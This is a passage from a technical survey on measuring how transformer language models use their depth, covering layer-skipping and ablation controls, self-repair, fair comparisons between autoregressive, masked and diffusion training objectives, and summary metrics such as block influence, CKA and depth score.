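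*Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so has an upper limit. It also counts how often the top token changes, averaged over 4,608 predictions per layer.

Researchers usually measure propagated effects one layer at a time, but a model that tolerates each small intervention may still fail under a larger one. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* swapped layers in a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters. Swapping single layers did little harm except near the input, but swapping blocks of eight layers in the middle reduced accuracy to chance.

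Removing two neighbouring layers differs from removing two distant ones. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse the previous layer's update. The cosine similarity between neighbouring updates averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. Updates from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned.

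Skipping only the first of two such layers removes an update that the second would have partly reversed. Skipping only the second leaves the first layer's update uncorrected, and skipping both removes two updates that partly cancel. Two updates of length 1 with a similarity of −0.2 add up to a vector of length 1.26, compared with 1.41 for unrelated ones. But skipping neighbouring layers leaves a larger gap in the sequence of computing steps, so it is hard to predict which pattern does more damage.

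Skipping a layer, or *zero ablation*, sets its update to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary reference point that can push a model far from its normal activations. *Mean ablation* replaces the update with the layer's average update, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the update from a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces it with a constant found by optimisation.

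Mean ablation replaces a layer's update with its average across inputs, which keeps whatever the layer adds to every input and removes only what varies. In the invented model that continues "The keys to the cabinet", layer 3 always adds the same push toward present-tense verbs, so skipping it changes the output but mean ablation doesn't. Skipping is the right test of whether someone could delete the layer to save computing time, but mean ablation is better for testing whether the layer does anything that depends on the input.

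### Later layers receive unfamiliar inputs

During training, later layers never receive a residual stream without layer s's output, so skipping the layer may disrupt them simply because the input is unfamiliar. A large effect would then be evidence that the network is fragile at that point, but not that it needs what the layer computes.

A useful control is to leave the layer in place and add random noise of the same size as the missing update. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) gives a suitable formula:

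noisy stream = h + ρ · RMS(h) · z

RMS is the root mean square of the vector's entries, z is a vector of standard normal random numbers, and ρ sets the strength of the noise. Noise added to h(s+1) matches the size of the skipped layer's update when ρ is RMS(update(s)) / RMS(h(s+1)). If skipping the layer changes later updates much more than the noise does, the content of the update matters. If the effects are about equal, skipping may change later updates only because it disturbs their input.

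The noise has to be proportional to the stream's length at each depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the stream's average length in LLaMA-3.2-1B grows from about 9 to about 942. A noise vector of length 9 would be about as long as the stream at the start and about 1% as long at the end.

Random noise is an imperfect match for the missing update because it may point in directions that don't affect later layers. Tao and colleagues therefore kept the update's direction and changed only its size to find out why the effect of skipping changes during training. In six small Pythia models, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence after skipping one layer rose from 0.072 at an early checkpoint to 0.122 at the end. Over the same period, the missing update grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the stream. With the updates rescaled to a common relative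 size, the divergence fell slightly, from 0.029 to 0.026. So the layers after the skipped one had not become more sensitive on average, and the larger effect of skipping coincided with larger updates.

This result depended on the perturbation's size. The response rose during training at a quarter of the common size and fell at full size, so a control needs more than one noise level. Tao and colleagues compared stages of training rather than depths, but the same distinction applies between layers. A late layer can have a weak effect because its update is small or because the layers after it respond little, and skipping alone can't separate these causes.

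### Other layers compensate

When researchers remove one component, others often change and partly restore the output, an effect called *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a 32-layer autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a certain player plays, and replaced one attention sublayer's output with its output on other prompts.

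*The Hydra Effect* compares two quantities. The *direct effect* is what a component adds to the answer's logit through the output head, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and later components can change their outputs. The two would match if those outputs stayed the same. When the ablated component was in the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention sublayer contributed more, which is the "hydra effect". Late MLPs also contributed to the recovery, because they normally lower the leading answer's logit and lowered it less once that answer was weaker.

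Earlier researchers suspected that this robustness came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but the model in this study was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

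If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many models, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Part of it, possibly 30%, came from normalisation alone. Removing an output that points along the stream shortens the stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies what remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, this happened in 100% of cases with zero ablation and 91% with resample ablation. Layer skipping is a form of zero ablation, so it is especially prone to this magnification.

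In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair occurs because some components always oppose an earlier signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. They consider this simpler than the view that backup components switch on when the signal is lost. To test the two explanations, they used four models that had to judge statements true or false. They varied the strength of the signal from the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, rather than deleting those neurons. Backup components should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough, whereas components that always oppose the signal should change in proportion to it.

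The responses were nearly linear, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the tasks and components differ. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions with readable links to words like "true" and "false", so the share that opposed the signal may not hold for the network as a whole.

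If they are right, skipping a layer may change the output only slightly because two opposing contributions disappear together. A small change would therefore not show that the model holds the same information twice.

Compensation also makes the output change smaller, but it raises the propagated effect, since later layers can compensate only by computing different updates. A layer with a large propagated effect and a small output change is therefore a good candidate for self-repair. However, these studies removed single heads, neurons or sublayers, and compensation for a whole missing layer may be weaker or stronger.

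There are several ways to check for it:

- Compare the direct effect with the total effect, as McGrath and colleagues do.
- Read out a prediction after every layer that follows the gap. In a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that performance usually dropped and then recovered after skipping a middle or late layer, but mostly did not recover after skipping an early one.
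- Repeat the skipped run with the normalisation factors fixed at their values from the intact run.
- Remove the layer together with its suspected backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used joint removal to identify backup attention heads, and scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Removing other sets of heads that did similar damage at similar depths scored only 0.40, so the method did not merely detect a strong disturbance.

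### Early layers have more layers after them

In an 80-layer model, a change at layer 1 passes through 79 more layers, while a change at layer 79 passes through one. If each layer made the change 5% larger, it would grow to 1.6 times its original size after 10 layers and 7 times after 40. Taking the maximum over later layers further favors early layers, because they have more chances to produce a high value.

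Disturbances do not always grow, though. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the stream and found that the altered stream became more similar to the original over the following layers. A fixed correction for depth would therefore be wrong in some models. It is better to measure the growth by adding noise with the same ρ at every depth and recording how much the later updates and the output change. If the response to noise falls with depth as steeply as the effect of skipping does, the skipping curve may mostly reflect each layer's position.

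Another option is to compare layers over the same distance, for example by measuring each one's effect on only the next five layers. The local variant also helps, because it prevents a change from building up. *DepthBench* (2026) excludes the first quarter of layers when counting strong effects, because those layers have strong effects in every design it compares. In 32-layer models, about 1% of the remaining pairs exceeded its threshold of 0.45 with standard pre-layer normalisation, compared with about 16% in a design that connects layers differently. Position alone cannot explain the difference, because the models have the same number of layers.

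An untrained model of the same architecture is another baseline. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) used this baseline with a different measure of depth usage and found that the scores of trained and random-weight models differed by at most 0.018 as a fraction of depth. A measure with such a small difference mostly reflects how the residual stream sums layer outputs and captures very little of what the model learned. The propagated effect may distinguish trained from untrained models better, but it needs the same comparison.

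### Single-layer effects do not add up

In the four-layer example, skipping layer 1 changes the update of layer 3 by 50%, and skipping layer 2 changes it by 33%. Skipping both changes it by 67%, not the sum of 83%, because the remaining fractions multiply (1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3).

Skipping two layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of skipping each alone. Suppose two layers both add the information that the subject is plural, and either one is enough. Skipping one leaves the output unchanged, so both look dispensable when tested separately, but skipping both removes the information. Ahmad and colleagues found a milder case in real models where two neurons carried the verdict. Slightly weakening both changed the downstream components by more than the sum of the separate effects.

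For this reason, Tao and colleagues caution that measuring the effect of skipping each layer separately does not show which layers can safely be removed together. The only reliable check is to skip the whole group and measure the result. Comparing that result with those from several random groups of the same size shows whether the chosen layers are unusually dispensable, and testing both adjacent and spread-out groups shows how much the result depends on the layers' arrangement.

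## Setting up a fair comparison between training objectives

Probes, lenses and layer skipping are each applied to one model at a time. To find out whether the training objective changes how a model uses its layers, researchers have to compare models that differ in their objective and as little else as possible, and test them in equivalent ways. Both are difficult because each objective usually comes with its own attention pattern and kind of input.

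### What changes along with the objective

Two published models trained with different objectives often also differ in attention direction, starting weights, training data, token budget, architecture, size and post-training. Any one of these differences could change how a model uses its layers.

Post-training can have a large effect on how much accuracy a model keeps when layers are skipped. Goel and colleagues skipped four of the 28 layers in two versions of Dream, the base model and one fine-tuned to follow instructions, and tested both on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model kept 68% of its original accuracy, and the fine-tuned one kept 18%. Both are diffusion models with the same architecture and pretraining, yet the 50-point gap between them is about as large as the 52-point gap between the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and the autoregressive Qwen2.5, also with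 four layers skipped. The base version of Dream also kept more of its accuracy on the other three benchmarks. Part of the gap between the two versions may come from which layers were skipped, because the method selects them using each model's own activations and may have chosen different ones.

Models trained on the same number of tokens can still differ in how much they have learned. On 100 billion tokens, an autoregressive model makes about 100 billion predictions that count toward its loss, a diffusion model about 50 billion, and a masked model with the standard 15% rate about 15 billion. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* reports that, in two models with the same causal architecture, the diffusion loss fell more slowly than the next-token loss early in training. Tao and colleagues found in small Pythia models that the effect of skipping a layer can grow during training, so a difference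 in this effect between two models may only reflect how far each has progressed in training.

Testing several checkpoints lets researchers match the models by loss as well as by tokens. Autoregressive and diffusion losses share a scale because the lowest achievable loss for both is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the order in which a model predicts the tokens. A masked model's loss is not on this scale, since the model always sees about 85% of the text.

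### Four ways to choose the models

| Design | Held constant | Still varies | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sizes from one family | Objective, attention, usually data | Depth and width, usually together | How depth usage changes with scale under one objective |
| Unrelated models side by side | Sometimes size or architecture | Most other things | That these models differ, but not why |
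| An autoregressive model and the diffusion model made from it | Architecture, size, starting weights | Loss, attention, extra data and training | What the whole conversion changed |
| Twins trained from random weights | Architecture, size, data, token budget | Loss, and usually attention | The joint effect of loss and attention |

*From Words to Amino Acids* compares models of different sizes within each protein model family. It treats comparisons between families as out of scope because some families differ in training data. If the same trend appears in families with different objectives, next-token prediction cannot be necessary for it. But this design cannot show that one objective produces a stronger trend than another.

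With unrelated models, the best option is to find two with similar architectures. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* pairs LLaDA-8B with Llama 3.1 8B for this reason, though the two still differ in training data and attention direction. Adding more models helps only if they combine attention direction and training objective in different ways. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compared the depths at which various psycholinguistic properties of words become readable. The profiles of encoders (models with attention in both directions, usually trained by masking) formed one tight cluster, and those of decoders (causal, autoregressive models) formed another. Adding more models of these two kinds would not reveal whether attention direction or the objective separates the clusters. The separation was also much weaker when the models received isolated words instead of words in context, so the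 choice of input matters too.

Comparing a diffusion model with the autoregressive model it was converted from removes differences in architecture and starting weights. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two such pairs: Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. For each model, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to an answer, kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimates, and computed the average layer number, weighted by contribution. They attribute the differences to the conversion as a whole, because the loss, the extra data, the generation procedure and the course of training all changed together.

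Finding no difference in such a pair is just as hard to interpret. The objective may not matter, or the conversion may have been too short to reorganise layers that already worked. A converted model's behaviour can keep traces of its original training. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained causal models on up to 50 billion additional tokens of masked text. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a converted 1-billion-parameter model still did worse than a 400-million-parameter model trained on masked text from the start.

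A useful control would be to continue training the original autoregressive model on the same extra data with its original loss. If this model's depth usage shifted as much as the diffusion model's, the extra training rather than the new objective would explain the shift.

### Why twins can differ in more than the loss

Twin models, which share a size and training data but have different objectives, come closest to isolating the effect of the objective. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* describes a pair with 160 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of the same text in the same order, and says they differ only in the training objective. But its appendix lists four changes for the diffusion twin: masking part of the input, using a spare vocabulary entry as the mask token, computing a weighted loss on the masked positions only, and making the attention bidirectional.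 The first three belong to the diffusion objective, but the last is an architectural change that could affect how the model uses its layers even without a change in the loss.

The researchers also give no estimate of how much two models with the same objective would differ by chance. They trained each twin once at each of three learning rates. In their pruning tests, which remove a share of the weights, they report the best run at each pruning level, so neighbouring points on a curve may come from different runs.

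*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) pairs autoregressive and diffusion models with the same width, depth and number of attention heads, but the autoregressive models use causal attention and the diffusion models use bidirectional attention.

Weller and colleagues publicly released the Ettin models, which pair an autoregressive model with a masked one at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and 7 to 28 layers. The two models in each pair share data, architecture and training recipe, but differ in loss and attention direction. They were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. Masked training hid 30% of the tokens for most of the run and 15% in the final phase, which gives about 590 billion predictions, compared with 2 trillion for the autoregressive models.

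Ettin would suit a study of depth usage. Each model has 236 checkpoints, so researchers could compare the pairs throughout training. The 400-million and 1-billion-parameter models both have 28 layers, which would help separate the effect of width from that of depth. No published study appears to have run layer-skipping tests on the pairs. Such a study still could not separate the effect of the loss from that of attention, and it would not cover diffusion.

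### Separating the loss from the attention direction

A design that separates them needs four models, one for each combination:

| | Causal attention | Attention in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | Standard GPT-style model | Possible, with a separate pass for every prediction |
| Diffusion loss | Model that predicts tokens in random orders | Standard masked diffusion model |

Comparing the two causal models isolates the effect of the loss, and comparing the two diffusion models isolates the effect of attention direction. Suppose the weighted average depth is 40% of the network in the GPT-style model, 38% in the causal diffusion model and 25% in the standard diffusion model. In an ordinary twin study, which compares only the first and last of these, researchers would find a 15-point drop and might attribute it to the diffusion objective, although 13 of those points came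 with the change in attention.

The causal diffusion model is possible because the masked diffusion loss equals an autoregressive loss averaged over all orders of the tokens. With σ for an order and σ(i) for the position that comes i-th in it,

diffusion loss = average over σ of Σ −log p(x(σ(i)) | x(σ(1)), …, x(σ(i−1))).

This is the loss for the whole sequence, before dividing by its length. For "The river froze over last night", one possible order is "over, night, The, froze, last, river". The model would predict "over" without context, "night" from "over", "The" from both, and so on. Standard autoregressive training uses the same formula but always predicts the tokens from left to right.

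*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* trains causal models in this way. At each step, the model also receives the position of the token it has to predict, because the next token in a random order could belong anywhere in the sentence. A left-to-right control should receive the same input, so that the added position information is not another difference between the models. The study compares likelihood and generation speed in models of up to about 350 million parameters but does not measure depth usage.

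Token order complicates even this comparison. A bidirectional model gives the same prediction for a set of visible tokens in any order, as long as each token keeps its position label, while a causal model can give a different prediction for each order. For a six-token sentence, a bidirectional model has to represent 192 different predictions and a causal model 1,956. For n tokens, the numbers are n·2^(n−1) and approximately e·n!, respectively.

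The causal diffusion models had worse perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, but averaging their predictions over several orders of the context removed the difference. So changing the attention direction also changes how hard the task is, and the extra difficulty might itself affect how a model uses its layers.

The remaining combination, next-token loss with bidirectional attention, takes a lot of compute. Attention has to stop before the token being predicted, so the model needs a separate pass for each prefix. Without this combination, researchers cannot tell whether the effect of the loss depends on the attention direction. Small models and short sequences may make the compute manageable.

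*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) uses a less demanding, partial control. One of its models is causal and trained on next-token prediction, but each example contains a masked copy of a passage followed by the original, and only the original counts toward the loss. When predicting a masked word, the model can therefore use text that comes after it. Both this training and bidirectional masked training fixed the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B. The same design could test whether access to later context changes how a model uses its layers when attention stays causal, although the two copies also make each input about twice as long.

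### Where to skip and where to measure

Once the models are chosen, they need equivalent tests. The autoregressive test skips a layer up to a random point in the text and measures only after it. For masked and diffusion models, *From Words to Amino Acids* measures at held-out positions instead:

1. Mask 15% of the tokens.
2. Pick a random 20% to 80% of the masked positions and 20% to 80% of the visible ones.
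3. Skip the chosen layer at those positions only.
4. Measure the change in later layers and in the output at the remaining masked positions.
5. Repeat this four times per protein and keep the largest effect.

In a protein of 200 amino acids, the researchers mask 30. If they happen to skip the layer at half of the masked positions and half of the visible ones, they skip it at 15 masked and 85 visible positions and measure at the other 15 masked ones. They also tried measuring at every position where the layer still ran, including visible ones, and found similar trends.

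In both protocols, the skipped layer still runs normally at every measured position, so a change can reach those positions only through attention in a later layer.

Effect sizes are harder to compare. Suppose the autoregressive test splits a 200-token text after position 100. At position 101, every earlier token has lost the layer's update, while at position 200 about half of them have. In the held-out test, at most 80% of the positions lose it, so some context always remains intact. Both protocols keep the largest effect, so the most heavily affected positions count most, which probably raises the autoregressive scores.

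The autoregressive test also takes its maximum over more measurements, which shifts the results in the same direction. In the 200-token example, it measures the 100 positions after the split, while the held-out test measures only 6 to 24 positions per repetition.

But bidirectional attention gives a change more ways to spread. The change can pass from a skipped position to a held-out one, back to the skipped position, and out again at a later layer. In the autoregressive test, nothing flows back to the positions before the split, so it is unclear which protocol gives higher scores overall.

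Comparing early and late layers within one model is safer than comparing raw scores between models, because the protocol stays the same. It still carries some risk, because a change at an early layer has more chances to travel back and forth between token positions.

Researchers could measure the mismatch by running both protocols on both kinds of model. For an autoregressive model, they would skip the layer at scattered positions and measure at untouched positions that come after at least one skipped position. For a masked model, they would skip the layer at all positions to the left of a split and measure at masked positions to the right. The number of measured positions and the share of altered context should match across models.

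### Choosing comparable inputs

Models trained with different objectives can have different context for the same prediction, even when they are given the same text. To predict "froze" in "The river froze over last night", an autoregressive model can use only "The river", while a masked model can also use "over last night". Hiding everything from the target onward would equalise the context. This is a reasonable test for a diffusion model, which has trained on heavily masked inputs, but the inputs would be unlike the training data of a model that always trained with 15% of the tokens hidden.

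Kong and colleagues measure how much the later context helps:

ΔH = H(x(t) | tokens before t) − H(x(t) | all other tokens)

H is the entropy of the diffusion model's prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. A positive ΔH means that the tokens after the target make the prediction more certain. ΔH was used to separate tasks that depend mainly on earlier text, such as working out which of two people received a gift, from tasks that depend on the whole sequence, such as filling in a missing phrase. All four tasks fell into the same groups with Dream as with LLaDA. The difference between the paired models depended on the task, so comparing them on only one group could be misleading about the effect of the objective.

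When one model fails on an example, a difference in depth usage could reflect the failure more than the objective. Kong and colleagues therefore used only examples that both models in a pair solved. For Qwen and Dream, these made up 86% of the examples in the gift task but only 20% in Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. This filtering makes the comparison fairer, but the Countdown results for this pair describe only the fifth of the problems that both models could solve.

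### Choosing a masking rate and denoising step

In a diffusion model, a layer might matter when almost all tokens are masked and do little when most are visible, or the reverse. Measuring at only one masking rate would not reveal this difference.

*From Words to Amino Acids* uses a 15% masking rate for both masked and diffusion models. This makes their inputs comparable, but it tests the diffusion models only at a low rate, where prediction is easier. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* draws the rate uniformly between 0 and 1, as in training, and masks each of 128 text sequences four times. Repeating the analysis without masking barely changed the pattern of similarity between LLaDA's layers.

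That is useful evidence about average activations, but it does not show what happens at masked positions in a layer-skipping test, since an unmasked input has none. It would be better to test both models at a masking rate used in training both, then test the diffusion model separately at low, middle and high rates, such as 15%, 50% and 85%. Averaging the results across these rates at the start would hide differences between them.

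The masking rate is closely related to the denoising step, but the two are not interchangeable. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes masked diffusion as time-agnostic, meaning that the correct prediction depends on which tokens are visible, not on the step number. Researchers can therefore, in principle, imitate a step by masking a text directly. However, some implementations still use the masking rate as an input, as MDLM does in its output head.

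Random masking can also produce very different inputs from real generation. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* tested LLaDA on GSM8K by generating up to 1,024 tokens in blocks of 32, one token per step. Halfway through a full-length generation, the first 16 blocks are complete and the rest are still masked, so the visible text is almost entirely to the left of the masked tokens. A random 50% mask leaves visible tokens on both sides of most masked stretches. During generation, the visible tokens are also the model's own predictions, and the sampler fills in the most confident predictions first. To study generation, researchers should measure on partly masked sequences saved from a real run.

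### Skipping at one step or at every step

To find out what a layer does at a particular step, researchers can take a saved sequence from that step and run it once with the layer and once without. The input is the same in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the layer. Researchers can also skip the layer throughout generation to answer the more practical question of what would happen if it were deleted.

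A layer can look important over a whole generation but matter at only a few steps, because errors accumulate. In standard masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the sampler reveals it. If skipping a layer causes one wrong token at an early step, every later prediction depends on that token, even if the layer makes little difference afterwards. Errors also carry forward in an autoregressive model, but it runs once per token, while a diffusion model may produce many tokens in one pass, so comparisons of generated text should report the number of passes for each model.

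Two studies suggest that some measurements change little with the choice of denoising step. Goel and colleagues found that the similarity between neighbouring layers in LLaDA followed largely the same pattern at every step. Kong and colleagues found that more than 70% of the important attention heads and MLPs were the same from step to step, although the connections between them varied more.

Kong and colleagues also varied the number of steps for Dream. On the missing-phrase task, Dream's weighted average layer was 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four, compared with 13.7 for Qwen. In their main analysis of the same task, which used three steps, Dream's average was 3.8. The number of steps can hardly explain why this value is so much lower, so some other setting probably differed. Dream's average is earlier than Qwen's in both analyses, but the size of the difference on this task is uncertain.

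### Caching and shifted outputs

Language models often cache the keys and values from earlier passes to save computing time. This does not change the result in an autoregressive model, because causal attention keeps earlier positions from depending on later ones. In a bidirectional diffusion model, revealing one token changes the keys and values at every other position after the first layer, so the cached ones are slightly out of date and reusing them gives only an approximate result.

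Caching can change the measured effect of skipping layers. In the main tests by Goel and colleagues, which cached the text before the current block, LLaDA scored 79% on GSM8K with all its layers and 74% with six skipped. With *dual caching*, which also stores the masked positions after the block, it scored 78% and 53%. The extra caching lowered the score by one point in the full model and by 21 points with six layers skipped, so a test that uses it may make the layers look more important than they are. Caching is best turned off when measuring depth usage. If this is too slow, all runs should use the same caching method, and a run with skipped layers should never reuse values from the intact model's run.

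Standard masked diffusion models predict each token at its own position (*Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions*, 2025), but a model converted from an autoregressive one may still predict it one position earlier. *BidirLM* (2026) calls this *masked next-token prediction*, and Weller and colleagues used it when they converted their causal models.

A model with this shift predicts "froze" in "The river ▢ over last night" from the position of "river". A lens applied at the masked position would compare the wrong prediction with "froze" and could make every layer look uninformative. Skipping the layer at "river" would also spoil the held-out test, because the effect on the prediction of "froze" would no longer have to pass through attention. With shifted outputs, researchers have to measure at the position before each measured token and leave that position untouched. They can check for a shift by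 masking a few easy words and seeing which position predicts them correctly.

### A checklist for published comparisons

- What differs between the models besides the objective? If they are described as identical, does the appendix mention a change in attention?
- Did the diffusion model start from random weights or from an autoregressive model?
- Are both base models, or did both receive similar fine-tuning?
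- Did the researchers match the models by tokens, by loss or by neither, and did they test more than one checkpoint?
- Is the difference larger than the difference between two training runs with the same objective?
- Do the tests alter a similar share of the context and measure a similar number of positions?
- Which masking rates did the researchers use, and did each model encounter them in training?
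- Did they skip layers at one denoising step or at all of them, and was caching on?
- For an adapted model, did they read each prediction from the right position?

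## Summarising depth usage in a few numbers

Layer skipping produces a grid of propagated effects, and each probe or lens adds a curve. To compare models, researchers usually reduce these results to a few numbers. Each number leaves something out, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### How far a layer moves the stream

The *relative update norm* is the length of a layer's update divided by the length of the stream entering the layer:

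relative update norm = ‖update(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

Csordás and colleagues average the ratio of the update's length to the stream's length over tokens, for whole layers and for attention and MLPs separately. The ratio's weakness is that it ignores direction. Any update half as long as the stream scores 0.5. If it points the same way as the stream, it makes the stream 50% longer, but the next layer normalises its input and so receives the same vector as before. If it is at right angles to the stream, it turns the stream by about 27 degrees.

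*Cosine similarity* measures the turn. For vectors x and y it is x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way. ShortGPT, a 2025 method for removing layers, turned it into a score called *block influence*, which *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) writes in this form:

block influence of l = 1 − average of cos(h(l), h(l+1)) over tokens

Block influence is 0 for the lengthening update and about 0.11 for the right-angled one. Unlike layer skipping, it needs only a single run over the data.

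Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that removing the layer with the lowest block influence can take a transformer from answering every example correctly to answering every one wrong, however close to zero that influence is. Their construction requires later layers to amplify that layer's small change, and the other layers to make large changes in dimensions that do not affect the answer.

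Csordás and colleagues use a different cosine, the one between a layer's update and the residual stream it is added to. They interpret a negative value as erasing existing features, a positive value as strengthening them, and a value near zero as writing something new. But a layer can do two of these at once. If the stream is (1, 0) and the update is (−0.2, 1), the cosine is about −0.2, which suggests erasure even though most of the update is in a new direction.

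### Comparing layers across models

Cosine similarity only makes sense if both vectors use the same axes. Layers of one model share their axes, but separately trained models do not. *Linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment) avoids this problem. Researchers run the same inputs through both models, store the activations in tables X and Y with one row per input, subtract each column's mean, and compute

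linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating either model's axes does not change it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found that this measure matched layers consistently across image networks trained from different random weights, while several older measures did not.

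High-variance components dominate CKA. Suppose two layers each have 11 uncorrelated features and share only one of them. If all features vary equally, CKA is 1/11, or 0.09. If the shared feature has ten times the standard deviation of the others, CKA is 0.999, although the other ten features are still unrelated. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives the general rule that a component's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance.

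A low CKA can also be misleading. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues reduce a curve of layer effects to its average position:

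depth score = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

The effect e(l) can come from any of the earlier measures. The paper uses a layer's propagated effect at later token positions, averaged over all the layers after it. For the four-layer example, with effects of 0.50, 0.33, 0.09 and 0, the score is (0.50 + 0.66 + 0.27) / 0.92, or about 1.55 (1.56 without rounding the effects first).

An average position can hide opposite profiles. Effects of (1, 0, 0, 1) give (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and effects of (0, 1, 1, 0) give (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. The first model depends only on its outer layers and the second only on its inner ones. Reporting the spread around the average would separate them:

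spread = √( Σ e(l)·(l − depth score)² / Σ e(l) )

The score is 1.5 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. It doesn't reflect how strong the effects are, since dividing all of them by 100 would leave both scores unchanged. The last layer's propagated effect is zero in every model, which shifts the score toward the input.

### Effective depth and other thresholds

*Effective depth* is the layer where a curve crosses a chosen threshold. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, define it in three ways:

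- The cosine between update and stream, averaged over whole layers, attention and MLPs, turns from negative to positive.
- The KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half of its maximum.
- The overlap between the top five tokens of the logit lens and those of the final output first exceeds 0.3.

For one 28-layer model on school maths problems, these definitions gave layers 16, 1 and 23. On two other datasets, the KL rule gave layers 20 and 24 for the same model, so its value of 1 probably comes from an early dip in the curve. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens.

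Any threshold is sensitive to small changes where the curve is nearly flat. Suppose the divergence starts at 10, stays at 5.1 for ten layers and then drops to zero. If the flat stretch were at 4.9 instead, the effective depth would be ten layers lower, although the two curves look almost the same.

The relative depth at which a task score levels off also needs a threshold. One reasonable definition is the first layer from which the score stays at or above a set share of its final gain over guessing. For example, a six-layer model might have early-exit accuracies of 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% on a task where guessing gives 50%. It reaches 90% of its 40-point gain at layer 4 and 99% only at layer 6, so the relative depth is 0.67 with the first threshold and 1 with the second. A curve may also level off because the task is too easy to leave room for improvement, even though later layers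 still help with harder tasks.

### Two explanations for high similarity

High similarity between neighbouring layers may indicate inactivity, but one very large activation channel (a single dimension of the stream) can also produce it. Some researchers interpret it as inactivity. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), for example, classifies late layers with similarities above 95% as "idle".

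Suppose the residual stream has one channel at 100 and 100 other channels at 1 or −1, and a layer flips the sign of all the small channels. The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is (10,000 − 100) / (10,000 + 100), or 0.98. Without the large channel, it would be −1. The relative update norm is only 0.2. Yet a later layer with large weights on the small channels would receive a very different signal.

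Real models have channels like this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four models trained with different objectives, including BERT and GPT-2, and found that between one and five of their 768 dimensions dominated cosine similarity in the later layers. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity between random tokens. These dimensions were less dominant in the models' predictions. The study compared tokens within the same layer, but cosine similarity is calculated the same way between layers. LLaDA has a dominant channel that inflates the similarity between its early layers.

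The simplest check is to recompute the similarity without the largest channel. Timkey and van Schijndel instead standardise every channel, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When comparing two layers, standardising each one separately hides some real changes, such as the doubling of one channel everywhere. A channel left out because it dominates the similarity may still be essential to the model.

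### The spectral exponent

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* proposes using a layer's weights to distinguish the two explanations. For a weight matrix W, let λ(1) ≥ λ(2) ≥ … be the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly W amplifies its input in different directions. The *Hill estimator* computes an exponent from the k largest:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ(i) / λ(k+1)), summed over i from 1 to k

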